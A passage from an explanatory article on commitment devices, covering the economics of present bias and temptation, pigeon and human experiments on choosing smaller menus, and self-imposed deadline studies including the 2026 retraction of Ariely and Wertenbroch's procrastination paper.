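# Commitment devices: paying to remove one's own future options

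## Why anyone would pay to have fewer options

A commitment device is an arrangement by which people remove some of their own future options or make them harder or more expensive to choose. Examples include locked savings accounts, self-imposed deadlines, contracts that fine a smoker for relapsing, and registers on which gamblers ban themselves from casinos. The standard illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses learns that the Sirens' song lures every sailor who hears it to his death on their shore, but he still wants to hear it. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), which presented the first formal model of the subject, opens with this episode, as does *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980).

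A modern counterpart is the Freedom app, which blocks websites on its user's own devices. Users give up access to websites they could simply decide not to visit. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, the economist Laibson (2018) counts such software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand among the few products on the market that do nothing except restrict the buyer.

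### Why more options should never be worse

A menu is the set of options an agent will be able to choose from later. If menu B contains everything in menu A, the best item in B is at least as good as the best item in A, because the best item in A is also in B. In symbols, if A ⊆ B, then max u(x) over A ≤ max u(x) over B, where u(x) is the value of option x to the agent. For example, a diner who wants soup loses nothing when the café adds cake to the list.

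An ordinary chooser can therefore be indifferent to losing an option they would never have taken, but has no reason to pay to lose it. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) points out that even a little uncertainty is enough to make such a person refuse a contract with penalties. *Commitment vs Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos) observes that when people will learn something useful before they choose, full flexibility is strictly better than full commitment for anyone free of temptation.

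The argument is valid, so a person who sensibly pays to shrink a menu must be in a situation where at least one of its assumptions fails. There are five:

1. Tastes stay the same between choosing the menu and choosing from it.
2. The later self will choose what the present self wants.
3. Options that are available but unchosen do no harm.
4. Choosing is free: it takes no time, attention or effort.
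5. Nobody else reacts to the menu.

Ulysses has trouble with the first two, though it is debatable whether the song changes what he wants or only what he does. The fourth is a problem for someone who likes set menus because studying forty dishes is a chore.

The third is less obvious, and *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) develops a theory of what happens when it fails. In the model, a person has a preference for commitment if they strictly prefer some part of a menu to the whole menu. They can have this preference even when they expect to resist temptation. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a diner choosing between fish and steak. The diner orders the fish whether or not steak is available, but turning down the steak takes effort.

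Gul and Pesendorfer give each option an ordinary value u and a temptation value v. For a single meal, a menu is worth its highest u + v minus its highest v. Suppose the fish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the steak has u = 2 and v = 2. The diner chooses the fish, because its u + v is 5 and the steak's is 4, but the menu with both dishes is worth only 5 − 2 = 3. A menu with fish alone is worth 5, so the diner would pay up to 2 to have the steak removed, despite eating the fish either way.

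### Present bias

Most of the economics of commitment devices is about the first two assumptions. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives a typical case, a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the work off. Such a change in preference when the time comes to act, without any new information, is called time inconsistency.

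Impatience alone does not produce it. Under exponential discounting, the usual model in economics, each further period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor δ. An exponential discounter may care very little about the distant future, but the weight they give to 1958 relative to 1957 is the same in 1956 as it is in 1957, so they have no cause to revise the plan. Strotz proved that no other discount function has this property, provided that discounting depends on how far away a date is. (Looking forward to champagne on 26 September because it is one's birthday is another matter, since the date stays special however near it gets.)

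Present bias is extra weight on what happens now. The standard model adds a single number, β, to exponential discounting. If uₜ is a person's well-being in period t, then in that period they try to maximise

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

When β is 1, this is exponential discounting again. When β is below 1, everything in the future loses the same proportion of its value, whether it is due tomorrow or in ten years. Over a few days, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore.

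Suppose a task takes effort worth 6 tomorrow and brings a benefit worth 10 the day after, and that β = 0.5. Today both lie in the future, so β halves both, and the plan is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. Tomorrow the effort is immediate and counts in full, while β still halves the benefit. The task is then worth −6 + 5 = −1, and the person drops it.

How much they would pay to prevent this depends on whether they foresee it. A sophisticated person foresees their own present bias. They know they will get 0 without a device and 2 with one that holds them to the plan, so they would pay up to 2 for it today. A naive person, who does not foresee the bias, expects to compare 6 with 10 tomorrow and do the task without help, so they would pay nothing for the device. The two people have identical preferences, and both skip the task if left alone. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore treat demand for smaller menus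 as evidence of sophistication.

Most people are probably somewhere between sophisticated and naive. Later models use β̂ for a person's belief about their own future β. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partly naive person has a β̂ between the two. In the example, anyone with a β̂ of 0.6 or more expects to do the task, because 0.6 × 10 covers the cost of 6. Someone who believes their β is 0.65 when it is actually 0.5 will therefore pay nothing for commitment, the same as a fully naive person.

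A smaller mistake can be more expensive. Someone with β̂ = 0.55 expects to value the task at −6 + 5.5 = −0.5 tomorrow, so they might sign a contract that fines them 0.6 on the spot for skipping it. The fine would be enough to make them do the task if their prediction were right. But the task will actually be worth −1 to them, so they skip it and pay the fine. Bryan and colleagues warn that partly naive people may bind themselves too weakly in this way, and that firms can profit by selling them such contracts.

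Even people who understand their present bias perfectly want commitment only when the bias is large enough to change the particular choice. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, takes 0.7 as a typical published estimate of β. At that value, the task in the example is worth −6 + 7 = 1 tomorrow, so the person does it without a commitment device.

The sophisticated person may also be wrong to pay. Bryan and colleagues discuss a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training run to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. She thinks the run is worth the pain but expects to change her mind once she is running. The contract helps her only if $1,000 is enough to keep her going and her earlier judgement was the better one. The second condition may not hold, because at mile six she has better information about how much running hurts than she had before setting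 out, when her memory of the pain may have faded.

O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly side with the earlier self. They judge outcomes by what a fully informed person would wish in advance about their own future behaviour, which they call the long-run perspective. Bryan and colleagues reply that this is an assumption that is hard to test. The assumption seems reasonable for a task whose costs and returns are known beforehand, like the one in the numerical example, but much less so for a runner who might develop a sore knee.

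### Two papers from the 1950s

Strotz's paper appeared in the 1955–56 volume of the *Review of Economic Studies*. It describes two strategies for people who have learnt to distrust their own future behaviour. One is precommitment, in which they bind themselves irrevocably or contrive a penalty for misbehaving. The other, consistent planning, means giving up on plans that they will not carry out and picking the best of the remainder. (In the example above, that would mean not counting on the 10.)

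Strotz wrote that people are often "willing even to pay a price" for precommitment, and his evidence came from ordinary life. He cited the Christmas Club, a savings plan whose low return made it hard to justify as an investment. He also chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He suggested that some workers who go straight from one oppressive debt into the next are precommitting too, since their creditors make sure the money goes where the workers had planned.

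He also noticed that if so many people have this problem, the theory seems to predict more precommitment than we see. He attributed its relative rarity to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which also makes people willing to pay to keep options open.

Schelling came to the subject from bargaining, where the fifth assumption fails. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (June 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying he won't pay more is no use if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Since he would now refuse any price above $16,000, a seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

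This buyer has no weakness of will, and his preferences will not change by tomorrow. He gains from having fewer options because this changes how the seller behaves, which makes the bet a strategic commitment. The seller therefore has to know about the bet, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Ulysses' ropes, by contrast, would have held him whether or not the Sirens knew about them.

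In a later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling traced the idea back to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, but not the book. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it in practice.

### Hard and soft commitment, and the problem of motive

Bryan and colleagues divide commitment devices into hard and soft. Hard commitments remove options or attach material penalties to them, as when a savings account pays no interest to a customer who misses a monthly instalment. Soft commitments carry only psychological penalties. Their example is a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", which its owner can empty at any time but would feel bad about emptying. The difference is one of degree, ranging from penalties so large that an option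 is effectively unavailable to a twinge of guilt.

Theory explains hard commitments much better than soft ones. In the β model, a label that people can ignore without penalty should have no effect, or at least explaining an effect takes some strained reasoning. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that soft commitments seem to be more common than hard ones.

They had also expected to open their review with a one-line definition of a commitment device, but could not write one, because many ordinary transactions restrict later choice. A concert ticket ties up money and an evening. A loan provides cash now and obliges the borrower to set money aside every month. Hardly anyone buys a ticket to guard against their own weakness, but somebody might take out a loan partly for the discipline.

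One definition of a commitment device is an arrangement that makes some future choices less attractive or rules them out, and that meets two conditions. Its main purpose must be to help a person carry out plans that their own behaviour might otherwise upset, and it must have no strategic purpose towards anyone else. Both conditions concern motive, so the terms of a contract cannot settle whether it qualifies. A season pass to the opera may be a commitment device if the holder bought it to become more cultured, but not if she bought it to keep her husband away from the football. The second use is closer to the strategic tactics Schelling described.

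Purchases that look like self-control can be especially misleading, because people may make them whether they are fully aware of a self-control problem or not aware of it at all. A shopper who buys a single chocolate bar when a box would be cheaper per bar may be keeping temptation out of the house. Laibson points out that a completely naive shopper would also buy just one, because they expect to want only one.

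He responds by counting only "pure" commitments, which bring no side benefit such as a tax advantage or more control over money within a household. Few devices qualify, and behavioural economists designed most of the devices in the research literature themselves. In his MIT lectures, *Psychology and Economics*, Schilbach (2020) uses a test that is easier to apply to a given case. He considers whether the person would pay something for the restriction if they got nothing else in return.

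### What counts as paying

The simplest form of payment is a fee. A writer might rent a motel room for the day to get some work done, and Schilbach describes gym-goers who were willing to pay to have gripping audiobooks available to them only at the gym.

People also pay for commitment by accepting lower earnings. Schilbach's lectures describe data-entry workers in India who could choose a contract that paid the normal rate if they met a daily target they set themselves, and half that rate if they missed it. The contract could never pay more than the ordinary one for the same work, so workers who chose it lost money whenever they missed their target. Strotz's delayed salary, which costs the worker some interest, is a milder case.

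A third form is a deposit that the person loses if they fail. This is weaker evidence than a fee, which is never returned. Someone who is sure of succeeding expects to get the deposit back, and may hand it over only to please whoever is offering the contract.

The last form is lost flexibility, which comes with every hard commitment, even a free one. A saver who locks money away at the ordinary rate of interest pays no fee but cannot withdraw the money to repair a leaking roof.

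Laibson reports that experiment participants who agree to restrict themselves are rarely willing to pay for it. His 2015 calculations suggest why. He considers an hour-long task, a person whose time is worth $20 an hour on average and whose β is 0.7, and a commitment contract that costs $5 to set up, including the hassle. At that price, a sophisticated person would buy the contract only in a small range of cases where delay costs little and the burden of the task hardly varies from day to day, or in cases where both the cost of delay and the variation in burden are very large. A partly naive person with β̂ = 0.85 would not buy it in the first group of cases once the price reaches $3.53.

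Few people will pay because they expect to gain little. Sophisticated people lose only a modest amount by procrastinating on a task like this, and partly naive people underestimate what they lose, while both see the price clearly. Laibson concludes that some people may accept free or nearly free devices even where a charge of a few dollars would deter almost everyone.

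## Laboratory choices between larger and smaller menus, by pigeons and people

Some of the earliest laboratory evidence that an animal will choose a smaller menu over a larger one comes from pigeons. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) first let pigeons choose between two seconds' access to grain immediately and four seconds' access after a four-second wait. The pigeons invariably took the smaller, immediate meal.

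Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. Pecking the open key led, after T seconds, to the original choice of meals. Pecking the restricting key led, after the same T seconds, only to the large delayed meal. The open key offered everything the restricting key did, so a bird with stable tastes had nothing to gain from the restricting key. The pigeons pecked the open key and then took the small meal when T was short, but pecked the restricting key when T was long.

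Ainslie (1974), in *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, found a weaker result with a different experiment. Pigeons could peck a key for a small immediate meal or wait without pecking for a larger one. Most of the ten birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour that appeared earlier, and pecking it prevented the small-meal key from becoming available. Three of the ten learned to peck it consistently. They didn't peck it when it had no such effect, so they weren't just pecking any key that lit up.

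### Why the preference switches

Exponential discounting cannot produce this pattern, but a hyperbola can. Suppose that a meal is worth its size divided by one plus the delay in seconds:

value = amount / (1 + delay).

A bird that pecks the open key will end up with 2 units of food after T seconds, while one that pecks the restricting key will get 4 units after T + 4 seconds.

| Wait T | Small meal, 2 / (1 + T) | Large meal, 4 / (5 + T) |
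|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The two meals are worth the same when 2(5 + T) = 4(1 + T), which gives T = 3. The small meal is worth more if the wait is shorter than that, and the large meal is worth more if it is longer. An exponential discounter compares 2 with 4δ⁴ whatever T is, so the preference never switches.

The three-second figure depends on how steeply the bird discounts. If the formula is amount / (1 + k × delay), the bird switches at T = 4 − 1/k, which is 3.5 seconds for k = 2 and 2 seconds for k = 0.5.

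Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference Reversal*, tested the reversal without a restricting key. They gave six pigeons a choice between a small meal and a larger one that came four seconds later, and varied the delay before both. The experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months. With almost no added delay, every bird preferred the small meal. As the delay grew, every bird switched to the large one on most or all trials. The reversal is therefore much more dependable than the use of a commitment device, which only three of Ainslie's ten birds had learned.

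### What the pigeon has to know

A pigeon that pecks the restricting key resembles the sophisticated person in the β model, who expects to give in and takes precautions, but the bird may be doing something much simpler. In Rachlin and Green's experiment, pecking the open key led to a small meal T seconds later, because the bird always took the small meal when given the choice. Pecking the restricting key led to a large meal T + 4 seconds later. With enough trials, a pigeon could learn which key led to the better outcome without expecting to face a choice, let alone to choose wrongly.

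Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, examined whether this kind of learning is enough. They compared four computer models that learn from reward and discount hyperbolically, and three of them cannot precommit. These three store a single value for each situation. If the agent prefers the small reward when the choice arrives, the open choice has a higher value at that moment than the large reward alone. Discounting both values over the same wait lowers them but keeps their order, so the agent still prefers the open choice however early it decides.

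The model that does precommit consists of many separate learners. Each discounts exponentially at its own rate, and the agent acts on their average, which approximates a hyperbola. An imminent reward gets much of its value from the learners that discount steeply, and that value drops quickly when a wait is added. A distant reward gets its value mostly from the learners that discount slowly, so it loses a smaller share of its value when the same wait is added.

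One simulated agent, made up of 1,000 learners, chose between a reward of 10 after one time step and a reward of 50 after fifty. It took the small reward about five times as often as the large one. When it could choose 100 steps beforehand, it took the route that led only to the large reward 2.3 times as often as the route that kept both available. The learners' average ranking of the rewards changed, although no individual learner's ranking did. Nothing in the program represents the agent's future weakness for the small reward.

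The pigeon experiments are good evidence that preferences reverse, but rather poor evidence of foresight. Ainslie's control condition shows that his three birds had learned what the early key did, which is different from predicting a lapse. A bird that avoided the open key before ever going through the sequence would be more convincing evidence of foresight.

In *Commitment using punishment*, Green and Rachlin (1996) let pigeons choose an arrangement that left a tempting small reward available but punished them for taking it. The pigeons chose this arrangement more often when the delay was longer. Occasionally they then took the small reward anyway and were punished. A person who did the same might be partly naive and have signed a contract with too small a fine, but the birds' behaviour can be explained without assuming they have any beliefs about the future.

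The same doubt applies to people, since economists often infer sophistication from the take-up of commitment devices. Laibson raised the possibility in 2018 that a naive person might choose an arrangement again because it worked out well last time, without any theory of why it worked.

### The pigeons' choice, offered to people

Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, ran a similar experiment with people. They asked 87 participants in Sydney how many weeks they would wait to receive, for example, $130 instead of $100, then repeated the question with both payments further off. Depending on the amounts, 33% to 37% became more patient when the payments were more distant, as the pigeons had, while 29% to 33% became less patient. A present-bias model cannot explain the choices of this second group, which are just as inconsistent.

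For each inconsistent person, Zhang and Greiner constructed a future choice on which the person's current and later preferences should disagree, then offered to fix the person's decision in advance. Between 16% and 31% accepted when this was free, but only 3% to 7% did when it cost a few dollars. Offers to penalize the tempting option instead of removing it were no more popular.

The oddest result was that only 44% to 55% of participants accepted an offer that fixed their choice and also brought the payment forward by three days. A sophisticated person should accept it for the restriction, and a naive person should accept it to get the money sooner, since they expect to choose that option anyway. Perhaps those who refused valued keeping the choice open more than getting the money three days earlier. However, the experiment gave them little reason to decide carefully, because only six participants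 received money for these decisions.

Zhang and Greiner also tested working memory, on the theory that people with more cognitive capacity might better understand their own inconsistency. Inconsistent participants with higher scores were no more likely to accept. Working memory may be a poor proxy for sophistication, since someone can be very good at remembering letters and still wrongly expect to follow their own plans.

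### Paying to avoid the effort of resisting

Everything so far concerns people or pigeons who would give in. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, by contrast, the diner who would pay to have the steak removed was going to eat the fish anyway. Written out, the value of a menu A in that model is

U(A) = max(u + v) − max v,

with both maxima taken over A. The formula also gives a value to the temptation on its own. If a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a cake has u = 1 and v = 3, the three possible menus are worth:

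- salad alone: 5 − 0 = 5
- salad and cake: 5 − 3 = 2
- cake alone: 4 − 3 = 1

From the menu with both dishes, the diner picks the salad, since 5 is more than 1 + 3, and this menu ranks between the other two. If the cake's temptation value is 5 instead, the diner picks the cake, since 1 + 5 is more than 5, and the menu with both is worth 6 − 5 = 1, the same as cake alone. People who expect to give in should therefore value the menu with both dishes the same as cake alone, while people who expect to resist with some effort should rank it strictly between the two single-item menus. An experimenter can test the theory and tell these groups apart by asking people to rank the menus before they choose a dish.

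Toussaert (2018) used curiosity as the temptation in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control through Menu Choices*. Her 120 participants each spent ten minutes writing about an incredible event in their lives, and an assistant picked one of the stories. The participants then had to watch a changing four-digit number for up to an hour and report it at five unpredictable moments, for $2 each time. Anyone who read the chosen story during the task would be paid for only four of the five reports.

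Before starting, participants ranked three menus: no story, the story, and a choice between them. The higher they ranked a menu, the more likely they were to get it. Toussaert also asked how much they would pay to replace a lower-ranked menu with a higher-ranked one, which filters out preferences they would not pay to satisfy.

| Ranking | What it suggests | By ranking alone | Counting payment choices |
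|---|---|---|---|
| No story, then choice, then story | Expects to resist, at a cost | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| Choice above both others | Wants flexibility | 34.2% | 16.7% |
| No story and choice equal, story last | Untroubled by the temptation | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| No story, then story, then choice | Dislikes having the choice at all | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Story, then choice, then no story | Wants to be made to read it | 4.2% | 4.2% |
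| All equal | Does not care | not listed | 9.2% |
| Any other | | 10.0% | 8.3% |

If people had ranked at random, about 8% would have been in the top row. Even the stricter count is three times that. Only one of the 43 people who gave this ranking thought it likely that they would read the story if they had the choice, and none of the 28 who remained after the payment choices thought so. They wanted the temptation gone even though they expected to resist it, which the β model does not explain.

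Participants may have wanted to remove the story partly for the money. An exploratory analysis of the experiment found that people who faced a temptation they had wanted to avoid did worse at the number task, apparently because they were resisting it or were just distracted by it. A participant who foresaw this would have a practical reason to remove the story as well as an emotional one.

By ranking alone, the group that wanted flexibility and the group that wanted the story removed were almost the same size. Counting payments as well cuts the flexibility group by half, but the other group by only about a third.

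### Do people pay too much?

If resisting a temptation is hard, someone may reasonably pay to remove it even though they would have resisted. They may also have misjudged how hard resisting would be. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to watch people face a temptation they offered money to avoid.

In *Pessimism and Overcommitment* (Ek and Samahita, 2019), 289 students in Brno did a task similar to Toussaert's, but the temptation was a button that gave them internet access and ended their paid work. They did one round without the button, then named the most they would pay to have it removed from the next round. A higher offer made removal by lottery more likely but never certain, so nearly everyone who wanted the button removed had to work with it there.

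Twenty-seven percent offered to pay something. About 23% of those facing the button had offered more than the temptation cost them in earnings, and under 5% had offered less. These figures are weaker evidence of overcommitment than they seem, because the task was very easy. Only four students pressed the button, and 87% answered every question correctly in both rounds. Since the temptation cost almost nobody any money, almost any positive offer was too high, and hardly anyone could offer too little.

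In a second experiment, Ek and Samahita (2022) made the temptation harder to ignore. They recruited 409 Americans online to transcribe rows of blurry Greek letters for 15 minutes at 50 cents a row. In the tempting round, ten YouTube thumbnails appeared under each row, and a video started playing in a window that the worker had to close first. Participants could offer up to a dollar to remove the videos. Forty percent offered something, and those offers averaged 27 cents.

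Only one of the two rounds counted for pay, so each lost row cost 25 cents on average. Any charge for removing the videos applied whichever round counted. Someone who expected to lose two rows because of the videos should therefore have offered 50 cents to remove them, plus whatever it was worth to them to avoid the nuisance of resisting.

Of the 383 people who ended up facing the videos, 19% had offered more than their lost earnings and 48% had offered less. Those who offered too little lost a total of $30.75, and those who offered too much lost a total of $6.42. By this measure, undercommitment would be nearly five times as large a problem as overcommitment.

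That comparison depends heavily on one adjustment. People get better at transcribing with practice, so a participant might complete more rows with the videos than without them even if the videos reduced their output. Ek and Samahita therefore subtracted 2.65 rows from everyone's second score, the average improvement among the 26 people whose videos were removed. They had not originally planned this adjustment. Without it, 29% overpaid and 16% underpaid, and the losses from overpaying were slightly larger, at $13.30 against $11.31. Some correction is clearly right, since the practice effect is obvious in the data, but 26 people is a small sample for deciding which mistake is worse.

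The individual labels are also unreliable. A person can predict their average performance perfectly and still do unusually well or badly in a particular 15 minutes, which will make their offer look too high or too low afterwards. Random error in the offers would have a similar effect, and researchers have explored this explanation further with gym contracts.

Ek and Samahita also tried to account for the unpleasantness of resisting the videos by asking people after the task whether ignoring them had been easier or harder than expected. They then classed people as overcommitted only if they had offered money and had been too pessimistic about at least one of two things, the difficulty of resisting and their lost output, and too optimistic about neither. By this measure, 17.5% were overcommitted and 24.3% had made the opposite error.

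The overcommitted did not rate their self-control lower than other people did, or expect to be more tempted. They expected the videos to slow them down more, but they transcribed more rows than the others. They seem to have underestimated how well they work under distraction. Standard models of present bias mostly leave out this error, which is the opposite of naivety.

### Paying to keep the choice open

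Some people want the larger menu and make use of it. Dean and McNeill (2015) had 124 participants choose between pay schemes for doing sums. One scheme paid 20 cents for 20 sums and nothing extra for more, another paid 40 cents for 50 sums and nothing for fewer, and a flexible scheme paid at both levels. Thirty-five percent of participants preferred the flexible scheme in the way that uncertainty about their own future effort would predict, and only 6% preferred commitment.

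These preferences also matched what people did. Among those who strictly preferred the flexible scheme to the demanding one, 37% did the smaller number of sums when they had the flexible scheme, compared with 9% of the rest. The result doesn't contradict Toussaert's, because adding up numbers is dull but not especially tempting to avoid for someone who has come in to be paid for it. But it suggests that whether people want fewer or more options depends a great deal on what those options are.

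Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, offered 357 survey-takers a Starbucks voucher for $5, or one for $7 if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email describing the website. Waiting was free for one group. A second group lost $1 from either voucher if they waited, and a third lost $1 if they chose immediately.

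| Group | Private voucher now | Publish now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14.4% |
| Choosing now costs $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone compares the 17 people (14.4%) who paid a dollar to wait with the 12 (10%) who paid a dollar to lock in the private voucher early. He concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty about how companies will use their data matters more than temptation. With so few people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

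The definitions matter more than the sample size. The 10% leaves out 35 people who also gave up a dollar to choose early, but chose publication. Counting everyone who paid to choose early gives 39%, far more than paid to wait. Cofone excludes the 35 because taking the extra money is the temptation in this experiment, so someone who takes it early is not guarding against it. They probably just wanted to finish the survey. But some of the 12 who chose the private voucher may have wanted the same thing, and the data cannot separate them from people who were worried that they would give in later.

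A present-biased person also had little to guard against. The vouchers arrived a week after the email, so even those who waited were choosing between future rewards. The β model predicts no reversal in that case, and so no demand for commitment. A low rate of commitment here is therefore weak evidence against temptation in ordinary privacy decisions, where the app or the discount is available immediately.

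Cofone puts more weight on the size of the changes. Charging for an immediate choice raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging for waiting lowered it by only 7, a change that was not statistically significant. But only 22% had waited when it was free, so the charge could not have lowered the share by more than 22 points. In the free condition, 78% of people chose immediately, even though waiting kept both vouchers available and came with the promise of more information. This is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for flexibility.

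## Deadlines and work targets people set for themselves

People who put off work often set themselves deadlines. The best-known evidence on whether this helps came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002), which has more than 2,000 citations. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026, after a failed replication and serious doubts about its data. Its two main studies are still worth describing because later experiments built on their design and one of their findings has held up.

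### The 2002 studies

The classroom study, as published, involved 99 professionals taking a semester-long course at MIT, who each had to write three short papers. One section, with 48 students, had fixed deadlines at the end of each third of the course. The 51 students in the other section chose their own deadlines at the start. These were final, and each day of delay took 1% off a paper's grade. Nobody got feedback before the course ended, so handing a paper in early brought no advantage, and students could work early without committing to an earlier deadline. A student with no need to commit in advance would therefore have chosen the last day for all three papers.

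Ariely and Wertenbroch studied a course in which one section had fixed deadlines for three papers and students in the other set their own. Only 27% of the students who set their own chose the last day of class for all three papers. On average, they chose dates 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course. They averaged 85.7 on the papers, against 88.8 in the section with fixed dates, and 77 on a final project, against 86. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they need deadlines but don't choose the best ones. When they counted only the students who had spaced their own dates about evenly, the gap between the sections shrank by 59% and was no longer statistically significant.

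This would be weak evidence even if the data were sound. The experiment assigned whole class sections, not individual students, to the two conditions, so any other difference between the sections could have produced the gap. The students who spaced their dates evenly may just have been better organised. Since both sections had intermediate deadlines, the comparison could not show whether choosing your own deadlines is better than having none.

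In a proofreading study by Ariely and Wertenbroch, 60 MIT students had three weeks to correct three texts of about ten pages, each with 100 planted errors. The texts came from a program that generates grammatical but meaningless postmodern theory. Students earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Ariely and Wertenbroch randomly assigned them weekly deadlines, deadlines of their own choosing, or a single deadline at the end. They reported that students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, had the shortest delays and earned the most. Students with only a final deadline did worst on all three measures, and those who set their own deadlines came in between.

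### The failed replication and the retraction

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants at an American university. They moved the work online, doubled the pay and the fines, and wrote their own instructions because neither of the original authors could supply any. About 93% of the participants who could set deadlines set early ones for the first two texts, and 89% did for the third. The deadlines had no detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings, whether participants chose them or not. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier had the same result.

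The replication was large enough to detect effects of the size originally reported, but it could have missed a small one, especially as fewer than half the participants handed in all three texts. In the 2002 data, everybody did. The task seems to have worked, since participants who found many errors in one text also found many in the others, with correlations of 0.79 or higher.

The original data, which Ariely had emailed to Hyndman in 2006, do not have this pattern. An earlier draft of the replication, *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (2024), compared the two datasets. In the original, the correlations between texts were low and sometimes negative. Students had also estimated how many minutes they spent on each text, and people usually round such estimates. In the replication, 145 of 162 estimates ended in 0 or 5. In the original, 38 of 180 did, close to the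 36 expected if the last digits were random. Many of the original students would also have lost money under the stated pay rule. The later version omits this analysis because, Hyndman and Bisin write, Ariely refused permission to include it.

On 31 August 2026, Data Colada, a blog that investigates questionable research, published *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026). It concluded that the proofreading data were "severely tampered with or fabricated to produce the desired results", as Poets&Quants reported in *Data Colada accuses Duke's Dan Ariely of tampering with data* (2026). A follow-up, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026), examined the classroom data. Ariely had acknowledged "serious anomalies" a few weeks earlier in *An Update* (2026), and wrote that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory. In July, Wertenbroch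 had asked the journal to retract the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

The article's results on performance should therefore not count as evidence either way. Its finding that people choose early deadlines when they could have later ones still has support, because Hyndman and Bisin also found this in their own data.

### Students who asked for deadlines and missed them

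The same two economists had run a different deadline experiment a decade earlier. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020), students in New York alphabetized lists of 150 or 200 words in their own time. One group of 81 had a week to do one list for $20. Another group of 197 had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. A list finished after its deadline earned nothing, so missing a deadline cost much more than in the proofreading studies.

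Many students still wanted deadlines. With one list, 31% of those who had the option set an early deadline. With three lists, between 33% and 62% set one for the first list, depending on the session. Students were least keen on deadlines at the end of the semester, when they were probably busiest and least sure how much time they would have.

| Share of lists completed | One list | Three lists |
|---|---|---|
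| Students could set their own deadlines | 57.1% | 36.8% |
| Evenly spaced deadlines imposed | not tested | 40.6% |
| Final deadline only | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The deadlines did not raise completion. The difference in the one-list column is not statistically significant, and with three lists the students who had only a final deadline did best. Bisin and Hyndman report that the gap between 36.8% and 47.0% is significant at the 5% level. A simple test gives the same result if it treats all 384 lists in the two groups as independent observations, but this overstates the evidence because a student who gave up on one list usually gave up on the rest. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from deadlines and weaker evidence that they do harm.

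The timing of the work suggests how deadlines could do harm. When the experimenters imposed deadlines, many students finished just before each one. When the first or second deadline passed, students with imposed deadlines had completed at least as many of the lists due as students with no intermediate deadlines. The students without intermediate deadlines then kept finishing those lists, which the others could no longer do. A student who starts the evening before a deadline and makes a mistake in word 90 may not have time for another attempt. Bisin and Hyndman think students were overconfident both about the task and about their willingness to try again after failing.

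A similar result appeared with a different task. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), who offered students $95 for 75 hours of study over five weeks. Over 60% of those with only the final target succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Researchers set these targets, so the experiment provides little evidence about the ones people choose for themselves, but it shows that splitting a goal into stages adds ways to fail.

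Economists usually read a self-imposed deadline as a sign of present bias, and some of the New York data fit this. Students who set deadlines rated themselves as less conscientious than those who didn't. They also had more small assignments due (4.2 on average, against 2.7) and spent more time socialising, so some of them may have set deadlines more to fit the work into a busy schedule than to stop themselves putting it off, and the experiment can't separate the two motives.

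### A wage contract that never pays more

People pay nothing when they set a deadline, and they may not think of it as a price. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) tested a commitment closer to a purchase. They ran a data-entry office in Mysore, India, for 13 months, and their main results cover 102 full-time workers over eight months. Schilbach describes these workers in his lectures.

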